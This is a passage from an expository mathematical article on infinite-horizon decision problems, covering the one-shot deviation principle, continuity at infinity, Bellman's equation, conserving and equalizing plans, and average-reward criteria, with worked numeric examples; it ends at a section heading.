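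A small change to the rule produces too many plays instead of too few. Let the agent choose 1 if every earlier choice was 1, and 0 otherwise. In discrete time, it chooses 1 forever. In continuous time, it can also choose 1 up to and including time 7 and 0 at every later time. Each 0 follows the rule because there was already a 0 before it, and there is no first 0 at which the agent could have broken the rule. Any other time would work in place of 7, so the rule is consistent with a continuum of plays.

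The traditional response is to restrict the plans or to treat continuous time as a limit. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, view continuous time as discrete time "with a grid that is infinitely fine". Later work by Stinchcombe restored unique outcomes by admitting only sufficiently regular plans. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, objects that some complete plans then no longer count as strategies, although a strategy was supposed to be any complete plan. Restricting the plays instead doesn't solve the problem. If we admit only plays in which the agent keeps to each choice for at least a short while, the plan "choose 1 at time 0, and 0 at every later time" has no outcome, even though it is clear.

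### Adding chance

Continuous-time models often include random movements, such as a fluctuating price. Modelers commonly treat chance as an extra player called "nature", but this player would need plans too, and in continuous time those might fail to produce an outcome. Rapsch's paper *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) removes nature as a player. Instead, chance selects a scenario, which determines the tree that the agents are in, and the agents learn about the scenario over time. The scenario includes the price path, so no plan has to generate it.

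The paper proves that every plan has exactly one outcome in the stochastic problem if and only if this is true in each scenario taken separately. Maximising expected utility also requires the agent's payoff to be measurable across scenarios, which means that statements such as "the payoff is above 10" can be assigned probabilities. Without measurability, a plan can have an outcome in every scenario and still have no expected utility.

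For problems in which agents choose actions over time, Rapsch shows that outcomes are guaranteed exactly when the relevant times are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty collection of them has an earliest member. The times 0, 1, 2, … are well-ordered. So are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … followed by 1, even though infinitely many steps come before the last one. The times 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are not well-ordered, and neither is the full continuum.

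Rapsch then looks for a way to keep continuous time. Suppose Alice and Bob act on a grid of times. Alice switches off after one step, and Bob sees this and switches off a step later. As the grid becomes finer, both switching times approach 0, so in the limit they seem to switch off together, and we can no longer tell that Bob was reacting to Alice. To preserve the order, Rapsch attaches an ordered series of extra instants to each moment of ordinary time. In the limit, Alice then switches off at the second instant of time 0 and Bob at the third. This gives instantaneous reactions a meaning by changing what counts as a time, but the two rules above still fail as plans in ordinary continuous time.

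### What is an endless play worth?

Even when a plan leads to exactly one endless play, whoever defines the game must still assign that play a payoff. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe a game in which two players with identical payoffs take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives payoffs of −1, 1/2, −1/3 and 1/4, and later payoffs keep shrinking towards 0. Never stopping gives a payoff of 1. This is consistent because the endless play is a separate outcome, and a payoff of −50 would be consistent too. The next section discusses semicontinuity, which concerns whether an endless play is worth about as much as the long finite plays that resemble it.

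If the agent collects rewards along the way, it seems natural to calculate the payoff from them. Suppose an agent can take 2 and leave, or enter an endless arrangement in which it receives 3 at step 1, loses 3 at step 2, receives 3 at step 3, and so on. Its running totals in the arrangement are 3, 0, 3, 0, ….

| Convention | Value of the arrangement | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| limit of the running totals | none, since they never settle | no answer |
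| lowest long-run level | 0 | take 2 |
| highest long-run level | 3 | enter |
| stipulated payoff of, say, 1 | 1 | take 2 |

The lowest long-run level (the limit inferior) is the value that the lowest total from step *n* onwards approaches as *n* grows. Temporary losses don't affect it. If the agent first had to pay a deposit of 5 and got it back at the next step, its total would start at −5, but the lowest long-run level would still be 0. The highest long-run level, or limit superior, is defined in the same way from the highest totals. Averaging the rewards themselves, which a later section discusses, gives 0 per step.

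Could backward induction tell us which value is right? Let *V* be the value of the arrangement at the start. After two steps, the agent has received 3, paid 3, and faces the same arrangement again, so

*V* = 3 − 3 + *V*.

Every number satisfies this equation. Finite versions of the arrangement don't determine its value either, since one that ends after 100 steps is worth 0 and one that ends after 101 steps is worth 3.

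The choice of payoff for an endless plan must depend on what the payoff is supposed to represent. The lowest long-run level of the running total suits an agent that wants to know what total it can eventually count on. The highest suits an agent that could withdraw at a good moment, but the decision tree should then include withdrawing as an option. A stipulated payoff makes most sense when going on forever has a consequence of its own, as for a traveller who never arrives.

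Chance complicates the choice of convention. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the payments begin at step 1, as before, or one step later, which makes the running totals 0, 3, 0, 3, …. The expected total is 1.5 at every step, so its limit is also 1.5. But each of the two plays has a lowest long-run level of 0 and a highest of 3. An agent that values each play first and then averages gets 0 if it uses the lowest level and 3 if it uses the highest. An agent that averages the totals first and then takes the limit gets 1.5. Expected utility, as the normal form uses it, requires valuing the plays first.

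Whether a best plan exists can depend on the convention. The waiting problem has no best plan if waiting forever is worth 0, but waiting forever is the best plan if it is worth 1, the limit of the payoffs for stopping.

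## When is it enough to check a plan one step at a time?

An agent with two actions at each of infinitely many steps has uncountably many plans, so it can't find the best one by working through a list. A simpler test is whether a plan is unimprovable, meaning that no one-shot deviation (a change at a single node) improves it anywhere. According to the one-shot deviation principle, an unimprovable plan is optimal from every node. The converse holds without conditions, because a plan that is optimal from a node can't gain from any change there.

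*An Infinite Extensive Form* (Ray, 2006) traces the principle to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic programming, the study of how a single agent should decide in stages. The principle also applies to games, because each player faces a one-agent problem once we hold the other players' plans fixed. We assume below that there are no chance events.

### Two comparisons

Suppose a carpenter's saw is either sharp or dull. At each step, the carpenter can cut or sharpen. Cutting with a sharp saw earns 1 and makes the saw dull, while cutting with a dull saw earns 0.4. Sharpening earns nothing and makes the saw sharp. The work never ends, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99.

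Consider the plan "cut when the saw is sharp, sharpen when it is dull". If *S* and *D* are the values of following this plan from a sharp and a dull saw, then *S* = 1 + 0.99*D* and *D* = 0.99*S*. Solving these equations gives *S* ≈ 50.25 and *D* ≈ 49.75. The tree has infinitely many nodes, but the future looks the same from every node at which the saw is in the same condition, so the carpenter needs only two comparisons:

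| Saw | Follow the plan | Change one action, then follow the plan |
|---|---|---|
| sharp | cut: 50.25 | sharpen: 49.75 |
| dull | sharpen: 49.75 | cut: 49.65 |

Neither change helps. If the principle holds for this problem, no other plan does better, however complicated it is.

The plan "always cut" fails the check. It is worth 40 when the saw starts dull, while sharpening once and then always cutting is worth about 40.19. This single change gains only about 0.19, but it shows that "always cut" is not the best plan, which is worth almost 10 more.

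### Continuity at infinity

The principle holds for the carpenter because events in the distant future hardly affect the total. To state this condition exactly, let *u*(*z*) be the payoff of a play *z*. For each number of steps *t*, let

*w*(*t*) = the least upper bound of |*u*(*z*) − *u*(*z*′)| over all plays *z* and *z*′ that agree for the first *t* steps.

Here *w*(*t*) is the most that can still be at stake after *t* steps. A problem is continuous at infinity if *w*(*t*) tends to 0 as *t* grows. The condition comes from *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine 1983, reprinted 2008), which relates endless games to long finite ones.

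Bounded rewards with discounting always meet this condition. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1. Two plays that agree for *t* steps can differ by at most 2 in each later reward, so

*w*(*t*) ≤ 2γ^*t* + 2γ^(*t*+1) + 2γ^(*t*+2) + … = 2γ^*t*/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 × 0.99^*t*. At the start, the total could be anywhere between −100 and 100. After 1,000 steps, the remaining steps can change it by at most about 0.0086. The bound falls to the same level after about 74 steps with γ = 0.9 and about 12,350 with γ = 0.999.

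Some problems satisfy continuity without discounting, although Ray describes it as "effectively the discounting assumption". One example is a problem with a fixed finite horizon, where *w*(*t*) is 0 after the last step. A less obvious example is the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik introduced in 1971. Two players take turns to bid for a dollar or quit. Each bid costs 10 cents, which the bidder pays at once and never gets back, and a player who quits leaves the dollar to the other. If neither ever quits, both lose an infinite amount, so the amount at stake never shrinks when measured in dollars. *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) instead measures it by the difference between the arctangents of the payoffs, which keeps all possible losses within a finite range. On this scale, a very large loss is close to an infinite one, so the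 game is continuous at infinity. Changing the scale doesn't affect the one-shot check here because, without chance, the check depends only on which of two payoffs is larger.

### Why the check works

Suppose a problem is continuous at infinity and a plan *s* is not optimal from some node. Then another plan *s*′ has a payoff from that node that is higher by some *g* > 0. Here is how to find a single change that improves *s*.

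1. **Cut off the better plan.** Choose a step *t* late enough that *w*(*t*) is less than *g*. Let the agent follow *s*′ through step *t* and *s* from then on. The resulting play agrees with the play of *s*′ for *t* steps, so it pays less than *g* below it. The mixed plan therefore still beats *s*.
2. **Look at the last change.** Along its own play, the mixed plan departs from *s* at no more than *t* nodes. At the last of these, the agent takes one action that *s* does not prescribe and follows *s* ever after, which is a one-shot deviation. If it pays more than *s* from that node, we have found the improvement. If not, we put back the action from *s*, and the payoff does not fall.
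3. **Work backward.** The departure before it is now the last one, so we repeat the test there. If no test ever found an improvement, we would eventually turn the mixed plan into *s* without lowering its payoff at any stage. But the mixed plan pays more than *s*, so one of the tests must succeed.

The second and third steps are backward induction, starting from the cut instead of from a final choice. Only the first step uses continuity, and a finite tree doesn't need it.

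The same argument shows how much a plan can lose if it only roughly passes the check. Suppose that no one-shot deviation gains more than η, valued at the node where it occurs. Undoing a change *k* steps from the start then costs at most γ^*k* × η, and all the changes together cost at most

η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 100 times the largest gain from a single change. For the carpenter who always cuts, the largest gain is about 0.19, so the shortfall is at most about 19, and the actual shortfall from a dull saw is 9.75. As γ approaches 1, the bound for a given gain grows without limit, so a small gain from any single change becomes less reassuring.

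### The all-or-nothing problem

Without continuity, a plan can pass the check exactly and still be as bad as possible. An example is the button-pressing game, which we call the all-or-nothing problem. With its actions renamed, going right at every step forever has value 1, and anything else has value 0.

The plan "always left" pays 0. If the agent goes right any finite number of times and then returns to the plan, it still gets 0. So no one-shot deviation improves on the plan at any node, even though "always right" pays 1. The first step of the proof above fails here because, however late we cut off "always right", the agent then goes left and loses the whole gain. In this problem, *w*(*t*) is 1 for every *t*.

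Ray uses a more forgiving game, in which the agent gets 1 if it chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent plans to choose *b* every time. However many times it has already chosen *b*, it can still get 1 by switching to a plan that chooses *a* infinitely often. But if it changes only finitely many of its planned choices, it still gets 0.

Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, explains the failure with a similar problem. An agent named Bob can leave at any step, for a payoff of −1, or stay forever, for a payoff of 0. If he plans to leave at every opportunity, staying for one more step gains nothing, because he would still leave at the next. Checking one step at a time therefore misses the benefit of staying forever, because the plan's later instructions to leave always "wreck" the endless play.

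### The endless centipede

In the all-or-nothing problem, changing a plan at finitely many steps does not help. In other problems, it can make the outcome worse even though changing the plan at infinitely many steps would improve it. An example is Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's two-player stopping game, in which the first player moves at odd steps and the second at even steps. Stopping at step *n* gives both players −1/*n* if *n* is odd and 1/*n* if *n* is even, and never stopping gives both 1.

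Suppose the first player always continues and the second always stops. Play ends at step 2, and both receive 1/2. At an odd step *n*, the first player would get −1/*n* by stopping and gets 1/(*n* + 1) by continuing, so continuing is right. At an even step *n*, the second player gets 1/*n* by stopping. Continuing once would delay the end to step *n* + 2 and yield only 1/(*n* + 2), so stopping looks right. Neither player can therefore gain from a one-shot deviation at any step.

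But the second player would do best by always continuing, which gives a payoff of 1. Delaying the stop by any finite number of steps only lowers the payoff, from 1/2 at step 2 to 1/4 at step 4, 1/6 at step 6 and 1/100 at step 100. These plans therefore aren't even a Nash equilibrium, which requires that no player can gain by switching to another plan. A single agent playing both roles could make the same gain, because the two players want the same thing.

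### Half of continuity is enough

The proof cuts off a better plan after finitely many steps and requires the shortened plan to be nearly as good. The argument also works if the shortened plan is much better. The principle therefore needs only the half of continuity that rules out a sudden loss when the plan is cut off.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove this for games in which players always know what has happened so far. If every player's preferences are lower semicontinuous, a combination of plans passes the one-step check exactly when it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is optimal from every node given the others' plans. When there are finitely many actions at each node, lower semicontinuity amounts to the following condition for every play *z*:

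the greatest lower bound of *u*(*z*′), over all plays *z*′ that agree with *z* for the first *t* steps, tends to *u*(*z*) as *t* grows.

In other words, as the agent moves along *z*, the worst payoff it can still get approaches the payoff of *z*. Streufert calls this condition lower-convergence, and calls the corresponding condition on the best payoff upper-convergence. Lower-convergence fails in the all-or-nothing problem because an agent that has always gone right can still end up with 0, however long it has kept going, so the worst case never approaches 1. It also fails in the endless centipede, where the payoffs for stopping approach 0 but the payoff for never stopping is 1.

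The theorem itself is more general, because the modeller may decide which plays count as close, subject to two requirements. The set of plays must be compact, which roughly means that any infinite list of plays clusters around some play in the tree. And if plays through a node approach a limit, the limit must pass through that node too. Payoffs don't need to be numbers, since the proof uses only each player's ranking of the plays.

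The result is older for a single agent. As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger recount, Matthew Sobel's 1975 work on dynamic programming assumed what amounts to the upper half of continuity. Blair (1984), in *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, showed that the one-step check needs the lower half instead. He gave an example in which the check fails without the lower half, and proved that the check works when the lower half and a weak further axiom both hold. Streufert (1993) later gave another such example.

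Lower semicontinuity is also weaker than continuity at infinity because the step after which little can be lost can differ from play to play. Capucci and colleagues note that continuity at each play is enough for the proof. Full continuity at each play guarantees a common step for all plays if each node has finitely many actions, but it may not if there are infinitely many. Suppose an agent first chooses a deadline, any whole number of days away, and works until then. On the last day, it chooses between two actions with payoffs of 1 and 0. For any *t*, the deadline could be later than *t*, with the payoff still undecided, so *w*(*t*) never falls below 1. Checking one step at a time is still reliable, because only finitely many steps remain once the agent has chosen a deadline.

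A corollary by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger covers this example without requiring continuity. If each player moves only finitely often on every play, the one-step check is always reliable, because each player has a last decision from which to work backward. The corollary therefore applies to every problem with a finite horizon, even if the horizon has no known limit.

### One agent or many?

The corollary also covers endless games in which infinitely many players each move once. Suppose a different person makes each choice in the all-or-nothing problem, and everyone receives 1 if all of them choose right and 0 otherwise. If everyone plans to choose left, no single person can change the result, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and correctly passes the check. When one agent makes all the choices, the same plan is a mistake, because that agent can change all of it. The plan still passes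 the one-step check, which evaluates each choice as if a different person made it and took the other choices as given.

In 1993, Streufert identified conditions under which this difference disappears. In Streufert's model, each generation makes its own choice, and their preferences are consistent with one another. Under a condition called biconvergence, the equilibria are exactly the plans that the first generation would choose for all of them. These plans also coincide with the solutions of Bellman's equations, which set the value of each situation equal to the most an agent can get from one action and the value of the situation that follows. In the all-or-nothing problem, the generations want the same thing but can still get stuck at 0.

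### When players can't see everything

If players don't know which node they have reached, they may not be able to change an action at one node without changing it at others. In the 2023 paper, Streufert therefore divides a game into "pieces". Each piece begins at a node from which the rest of the game forms a game of its own, and lasts until the next such node. Given lower-convergence, a combination of plans is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing their actions within a single piece.

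Streufert illustrates the method with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Each day, a wolf decides whether to attack. If it attacks, a child cries out involuntarily and the game ends after the town responds. If it doesn't, the child decides whether to raise a false alarm. The townspeople can't tell a false alarm from a real one. Each day's rewards count for a tenth as much as the previous day's.

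Suppose the wolf never attacks, the child always cries, and the town never comes. On the first day, the town gets 0.444… by staying at home and would get 0.244… by answering the false alarm. The wolf gets 0.555… whether it attacks or not, and the child gets 0.222… whether it cries or keeps quiet. Similar comparisons hold on every later day, so nobody ever gains by changing their behaviour for one day. Each player has infinitely many other plans, but these comparisons are enough to show that the three plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

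The work saved by checking a plan piece by piece depends on how many pieces the game has. In poker, hidden cards prevent any later part of the game from being analyzed separately, so the whole game is one piece and this method is no easier than checking complete plans.

### Can the principle do without continuity?

Samson Abramsky and Viktor Winschel proved a version of the principle for infinite games without discounting in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012). They consider only "strongly convergent" plans, which always end the game after finitely many steps. Capucci and colleagues object that what this paper calls a subgame-perfect equilibrium is closer to a plan that passes the one-step check. Its equivalence to the usual concept, which lets a player change infinitely many actions at once, still requires continuity.

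The disagreement is largely about whether endless plays count. In Bob's problem, the plan to leave at every opportunity is strongly convergent. If only finite plays have payoffs, every available payoff is −1 and the plan is optimal. It is a mistake only if staying forever is a possible outcome with a payoff of 0. Excluding endless plays makes sense for an activity that must stop eventually, but for a repeated game or a system meant to run forever, it would remove the outcomes that matter most.

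### What the other half of continuity does

A check can be reliable even if no plan passes it, as in the waiting problem. If a plan prescribes stopping at one step and again at some later step, the agent gets more by waiting at the earlier one. If a plan prescribes only waiting after some point, the agent gets nothing by following it from there and would do better to stop. The check correctly rejects every plan, because the problem has no best plan.

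Upper semicontinuity and compactness together guarantee that a best plan exists. To see why, suppose one agent has finitely many actions at each node, and take a sequence of plays whose payoffs approach the optimal value *V*. Infinitely many of these plays must begin with the same action, infinitely many of those must share a second action, and so on. The shared actions form a play *z*, and for any number of steps, some plays in the sequence agree with *z* that far and have payoffs as close to *V* as we like. By upper semicontinuity, the payoff of *z* can't be less than *V*, so *z* has payoff *V* and the plan that leads to it is a best plan.

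In the waiting problem, plays that stop later and later have payoffs approaching 1. They begin with longer and longer runs of "wait", so their limit is the play on which the agent waits forever. That play has a payoff of only 0, so upper semicontinuity fails. In Savage's example, where a person can choose any income below $100,000, compactness fails instead. The incomes $99,000, $99,900, $99,990 and so on approach $100,000, which isn't one of the options.

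The two halves of continuity protect against different problems. Streufert has an example where both halves fail. An agent named Eda can leave at any step. Leaving at an even step gives her a payoff of 1, leaving at an odd step gives −1, and staying forever gives 0.

| Problem | Upper half | Lower half | Best plan | One-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finitely many actions, bounded discounted rewards | holds | holds | exists | reliable |
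| waiting problem | fails | holds | none | reliable |
| all-or-nothing problem | holds | fails | exists | unreliable |
| Eda's problem | fails | fails | exists | reliable |

Eda's best plan is to leave at an even step. We can find it with the one-step check, because if a plan is worth less than 1 from an even step, Eda would gain by leaving at once, and from an odd step Eda can wait for the next even one. The continuity conditions are therefore sufficient for the check to work, but not necessary. When one of them fails, the check is no longer guaranteed to work, and we have to examine the particular problem.

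With several players, one player's reactions can create or remove a best plan for another. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger consider a more elaborate waiting problem. At the first stage, the agent can stop with any payoff from 0 up to but not including 1/2. At later stages, the upper limit rises to 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and never stopping pays 0. An agent acting alone has no best plan. In a two-player version, a second player, who is indifferent between all outcomes, decides at every other stage. If the second player would stop at stage 2 and give the first player 0.6, the first player should pass at stage 1, where stopping pays less than 1/2. With suitable choices at later stages, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the first player has a best plan because the second player decides when to stop.

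The opposite can happen in a game with only two moves, which Ray takes from work by Martin Hellwig and colleagues. The first player picks a number *a* between −1 and 1, and the second then picks a number *b* between −1 and 2. The first player receives *a* − *b* and the second receives *a* × *b*. The second player's best reply is −1 when *a* is negative and 2 when *a* is positive, and any reply is equally good when *a* is 0. If the second player would answer 0 with 2, the first player has no best choice, because negative numbers give a higher payoff the closer they are to 0, but 0 itself gives −2. If the second player would answer 0 with −1, the first player should choose 0 and receive 1. Both payoffs are continuous, but the second player's best reply jumps at 0, and the first player has a best choice only if the reply to 0 is −1.

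### Checking a plan with estimated values

The one-step check compares the actual payoff from following the plan with the actual payoff from changing one action. In practice, an agent often works with estimates of each node's value. A natural test of these estimates is whether the value at each node equals the value at the next node the plan reaches.

Streufert shows how this test can mislead with an agent named Ann, who can leave at any step and receive 1, or stay forever and receive 0. Suppose Ann plans to stay forever and values every node at 1. Her estimates are consistent from step to step, and she could still get 1 from any node. By these estimates, staying is as good as leaving, so her plan appears to pass the one-step check, but she receives 0 if she follows it. She could value every node at 0.3 or 0.7 just as consistently, although leaving would then look better than staying.

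This can't happen when both halves of continuity hold. Streufert proves that estimates then equal the plan's actual payoff, provided they agree from step to step and stay within the range of payoffs still possible. The upper half rules out overestimates like Ann's, and the lower half rules out underestimates. A check that uses estimated values may therefore need both halves, while a check that uses actual payoffs needs only the lower one. If Ann compared actual payoffs, she would see that leaving gives her 1 and her plan gives her 0. She misses this when she uses estimates because a payoff of 1 always remains available under her plan, though she never collects it. In problems without discounting, such a plan is called conserving but not equalizing.

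## What happens when rewards are added up without discounting?

Discounting makes whatever happens after step *t* matter less and less as *t* grows. When rewards are added up without it, a reward a million steps away counts as much as one today, so the amount still at stake need not shrink. Whether the one-step check still works then depends largely on whether the rewards are positive or negative.

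### Bellman's equation

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, studied systems whose condition at any time can be described by a few quantities, called the state. For the carpenter, the state is whether the saw is sharp or dull. Let *V*(*s*) be the optimal value from state *s*, *r*(*s*, *a*) the reward for taking action *a* there, and *s*′ the state that follows. Bellman's equation is

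*V*(*s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E stands for the expected value. (With infinitely many actions, the maximum becomes a least upper bound.) The carpenter's values of 50.25 and 49.75 satisfy this equation when γ is 0.99.

If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution. Suppose two bounded solutions differ by at most *d*. Both are multiplied by γ on the right-hand side of the equation, so they can differ by at most γ*d*. Repeating the argument gives bounds of γ²*d*, γ³*d* and so on, which approach zero, so the two solutions are identical.

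When γ is 1, this argument gives us nothing, and there can be many solutions. In the waiting problem, where stopping at step *n* pays 1 − 1/*n* and waiting forever pays 0, the equation before the agent stops is

*V*(*n*) = the larger of 1 − 1/*n* and *V*(*n* + 1).

The true optimal value, 1 at every step, satisfies this equation, but so does any larger constant. For example, 5 at every step is a solution because an agent that could get 5 by waiting would be right to wait.

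### Rewards of one sign

David Blackwell's 1967 work on "positive dynamic programming" covers problems in which no reward is negative. Their optimal value is the smallest non-negative solution of Bellman's equation, which is 1 in the waiting problem. Ralph Strauch's 1966 work on "negative dynamic programming" covers problems in which no reward is positive. Their optimal value is the largest non-positive solution.

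The names can be confusing because some authors minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Bertsekas does this in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, so there the total cost falls as the number of steps grows in Blackwell's problems and rises in Strauch's. We use rewards throughout.

In a positive problem, every unimprovable plan is optimal. Let *W*(*s*) be what such a plan collects from state *s*. No single change of action improves the plan, so *W* satisfies Bellman's equation. It is also non-negative. Since *V* is the smallest non-negative solution, *W* is at least *V*, and since no plan can collect more than *V*, *W* equals *V*.

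In a negative problem, this argument fails because *W* may be one of the smaller solutions. In a penalty version of the all-or-nothing problem, the agent loses 1 the first time it goes left, and every other reward is 0. Going right forever gives a total reward of 0, and any other play gives −1. The plan "always left" gives −1, yet it is unimprovable, because an agent that goes right once and then returns to the plan still loses 1 at the next step. For the state before the agent has gone left, any value from −1 to 0 satisfies Bellman's equation. The optimal value is 0, the largest of these, but the plan's value is −1.

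A plan is conserving if each of its actions attains the maximum in Bellman's equation with the true optimal value *V*. In a negative problem, every conserving plan is optimal. "Always left" isn't conserving, since going left gives up an optimal value of 0 for a loss of 1. In a positive problem, a conserving plan may be worthless, as "always wait" is in the waiting problem. It is conserving because the optimal value is still 1 after each delay.

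| Plan | Rewards | Unimprovable? | Conserving? | Payoff | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always wait (waiting problem) | never negative | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| always left (penalty problem) | never positive | yes | no | −1 | 0 |

The two halves of continuity account for this difference. If rewards are never negative, the agent can't lose what it has already collected, so the final payoff is at least the running total. This gives lower semicontinuity, which the one-step check requires. If rewards are never positive, the final payoff is at most the running total, which gives upper semicontinuity.

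### Conserving and equalizing

Lester Dubins and Savage found a test that works for both kinds of problem and published it in their 1965 book on gambling, *How to Gamble If You Must*. A plan is optimal exactly when it is both conserving and equalizing. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, states the two conditions for problems in which the rewards of every plan have a finite expected total even if we ignore their signs:

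- Conserving: *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*s*′)] = *V*(*s*) at every state the plan reaches, where *a* is the action it prescribes.
- Equalizing: E[*V*(*s*ₙ)] tends to 0 as *n* grows, where *s*ₙ is the state after *n* steps.

To see why both are necessary, define the loss from an action as *V*(*s*) − *r*(*s*, *a*) − E[*V*(*s*′)]. This is the amount by which the action lowers what the agent can still hope to get in total, and it is never negative. Adding up the first *n* steps gives

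*V*(*s*₀) = expected rewards so far + expected losses so far + E[*V*(*s*ₙ)].

As *n* grows, the expected total reward over the first *n* steps approaches the plan's payoff. The plan therefore falls short of the optimal value by its total expected losses plus the limit of E[*V*(*s*ₙ)]. This limit can't be negative, because *V*(*s*ₙ) is at least the plan's expected reward after step *n*, which tends to 0. So the shortfall is zero only if both the losses and the limit are zero.

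For "always wait", the loss at each step is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the plan is conserving. But E[*V*(*s*ₙ)] is 1 for every *n*, so it is not equalizing, and its shortfall is 0 + 1 = 1. The plan of waiting until step 100 and then stopping is equalizing, because the agent has nothing left to collect after it stops, but it isn't conserving, because stopping loses 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Every plan in the waiting problem fails one of the conditions, because the agent gives up some value if it stops and collects none if it never does.

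The same calculation shows why conserving is enough in a negative problem. *V* is never above 0 there, so the limit of E[*V*(*s*ₙ)] can't be positive. It can't be negative either, so it must be 0.

"Thrifty" is another name for conserving. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) applies the test to problems such as flying an aircraft to its destination without a collision. Here *V* is the best available chance of success. A pilot who could circle safely forever would conserve that chance without ever landing. The paper's theorem that an optimal plan exists excludes such cases by assuming that every plan reaches the target or the unsafe region in finite time.

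Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, write that the test holds "in great generality". For many economic models, they also give an alternative that combines an Euler equation with a transversality condition. Roughly, the Euler equation means the agent can't gain by shifting a little consumption between neighbouring periods, and the transversality condition means the value of whatever the agent leaves unspent tends to zero.

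### Small losses and simple plans

If no plan is optimal, an agent that settles for losing only a little at each step can end up with nothing, as in an example from Hordijk. At stage *n*, the agent can collect a total of (1 − 1/*n*) × 2ⁿ or try to move up a stage. The attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and otherwise the agent gets nothing. The optimal value at stage *n* is 2ⁿ, so collecting at stage 10 loses about 102 out of 1,024, and collecting at any stage loses more than 1. An agent that refuses to lose more than 1 at any step will therefore never collect, and its payoff is 0.

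A percentage limit works better here. If the agent is willing to lose 1% of the optimal value, it can collect at stage 100 or any later stage. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits Donald Ornstein with the general result for positive problems with countably many states. For any chosen fraction, some stationary plan, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, loses no more than that fraction of the optimal value.

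Stationary plans can do much worse in negative problems. Suppose an agent must pay a fee at every step and may choose any amount above zero. Under a stationary plan, the agent pays the same fee each time, so its losses grow without limit. If it instead starts at 0.01 and halves the fee at every step, it loses only 0.02 in total, and a small enough first fee brings the total as close to 0 as we like. Feinberg explains that stationary plans can fall short this way only because of states where the optimal value is 0 and no action is conserving.

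Hordijk proves that a stationary optimal plan always exists when there are finitely many states and finitely many actions. Having finitely many states alone isn't enough. In another of Hordijk's examples, the agent chooses two probabilities at each step, *a* for receiving a prize of 1 and *b* for receiving a prize of 2, where *b* may not exceed the square root of *a*. If it receives neither prize, it tries again. The expected prize is (*a* + 2*b*)/(*a* + *b*). When *b* equals the square root of *a*, this is about 1.91 for *a* = 0.01 and about 1.99 for *a* = 0.0001, and it approaches 2 as *a* approaches 0. But if *a* is 0, *b* must also be 0, and the agent never receives a prize.

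### Average reward

When rewards keep coming forever, their total may be infinite for every sensible plan. A carpenter who earns 1 at every second step and one who earns 0.4 at every step both earn an infinite amount. The usual remedy is to compare the average reward per step, (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*, as *n* grows. The first carpenter averages 0.5 and the second 0.4.

The difficulty is that any finite number of rewards has no effect on this average in the limit. A worker who earns 1 at every step has the same average whether they start immediately or after 1,000 idle steps.

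| Steps | Average if work starts immediately | Average if it starts after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999 |
| limit | 1 | 1 |

Starting late is worse at each of the first 1,000 steps and no better afterward, so starting immediately dominates it. Yet both plans have the highest possible long-run average reward, and this would hold even if the delay were a billion steps.

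*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives an example where chance determines the delay. An agent receives no reward until it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and it reaches that state with probability ε per step. The long-run average reward is 1 for every ε above 0, but 0 when ε is 0. With ε at one in a million, the agent goes a million steps on average without reward, and its long-run average is still 1.

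A plan can even lose an unlimited amount of reward without lowering its average. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, consider agents that must learn how their actions affect the world. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action.) For a typical learning method, the total shortfall after *T* steps grows roughly like the square root of *T*. If it equaled the square root, the agent would be 1,000 behind after a million steps, but only 0.001 per step. The shortfall per step tends to 0 even though the total grows without limit. Wang and Si construct a plan that avoids this unlimited growth in the worst case they consider. The agent follows the best plan for the worst-case model, keeps testing that model against what it observes, and switches to learning if the two disagree.

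The word "average" is also ambiguous when chance is involved. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2015) describes an agent that can earn 0 or 1 at every step. The agent divides time into blocks, each far longer than all the earlier ones combined. At the start of each block, it chooses at random whether to earn 0 or 1 throughout that block. If the chance of choosing 0 is 5%, the expected average is 0.95 at every late step. But the agent is certain to choose 0 in infinitely many blocks, and by the end of each such block its actual average has fallen almost to 0. The long-run value is therefore 0.95 if the expected value is taken first, but 0 if the lowest long-run average of each play is taken first.

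### Bias and overtaking

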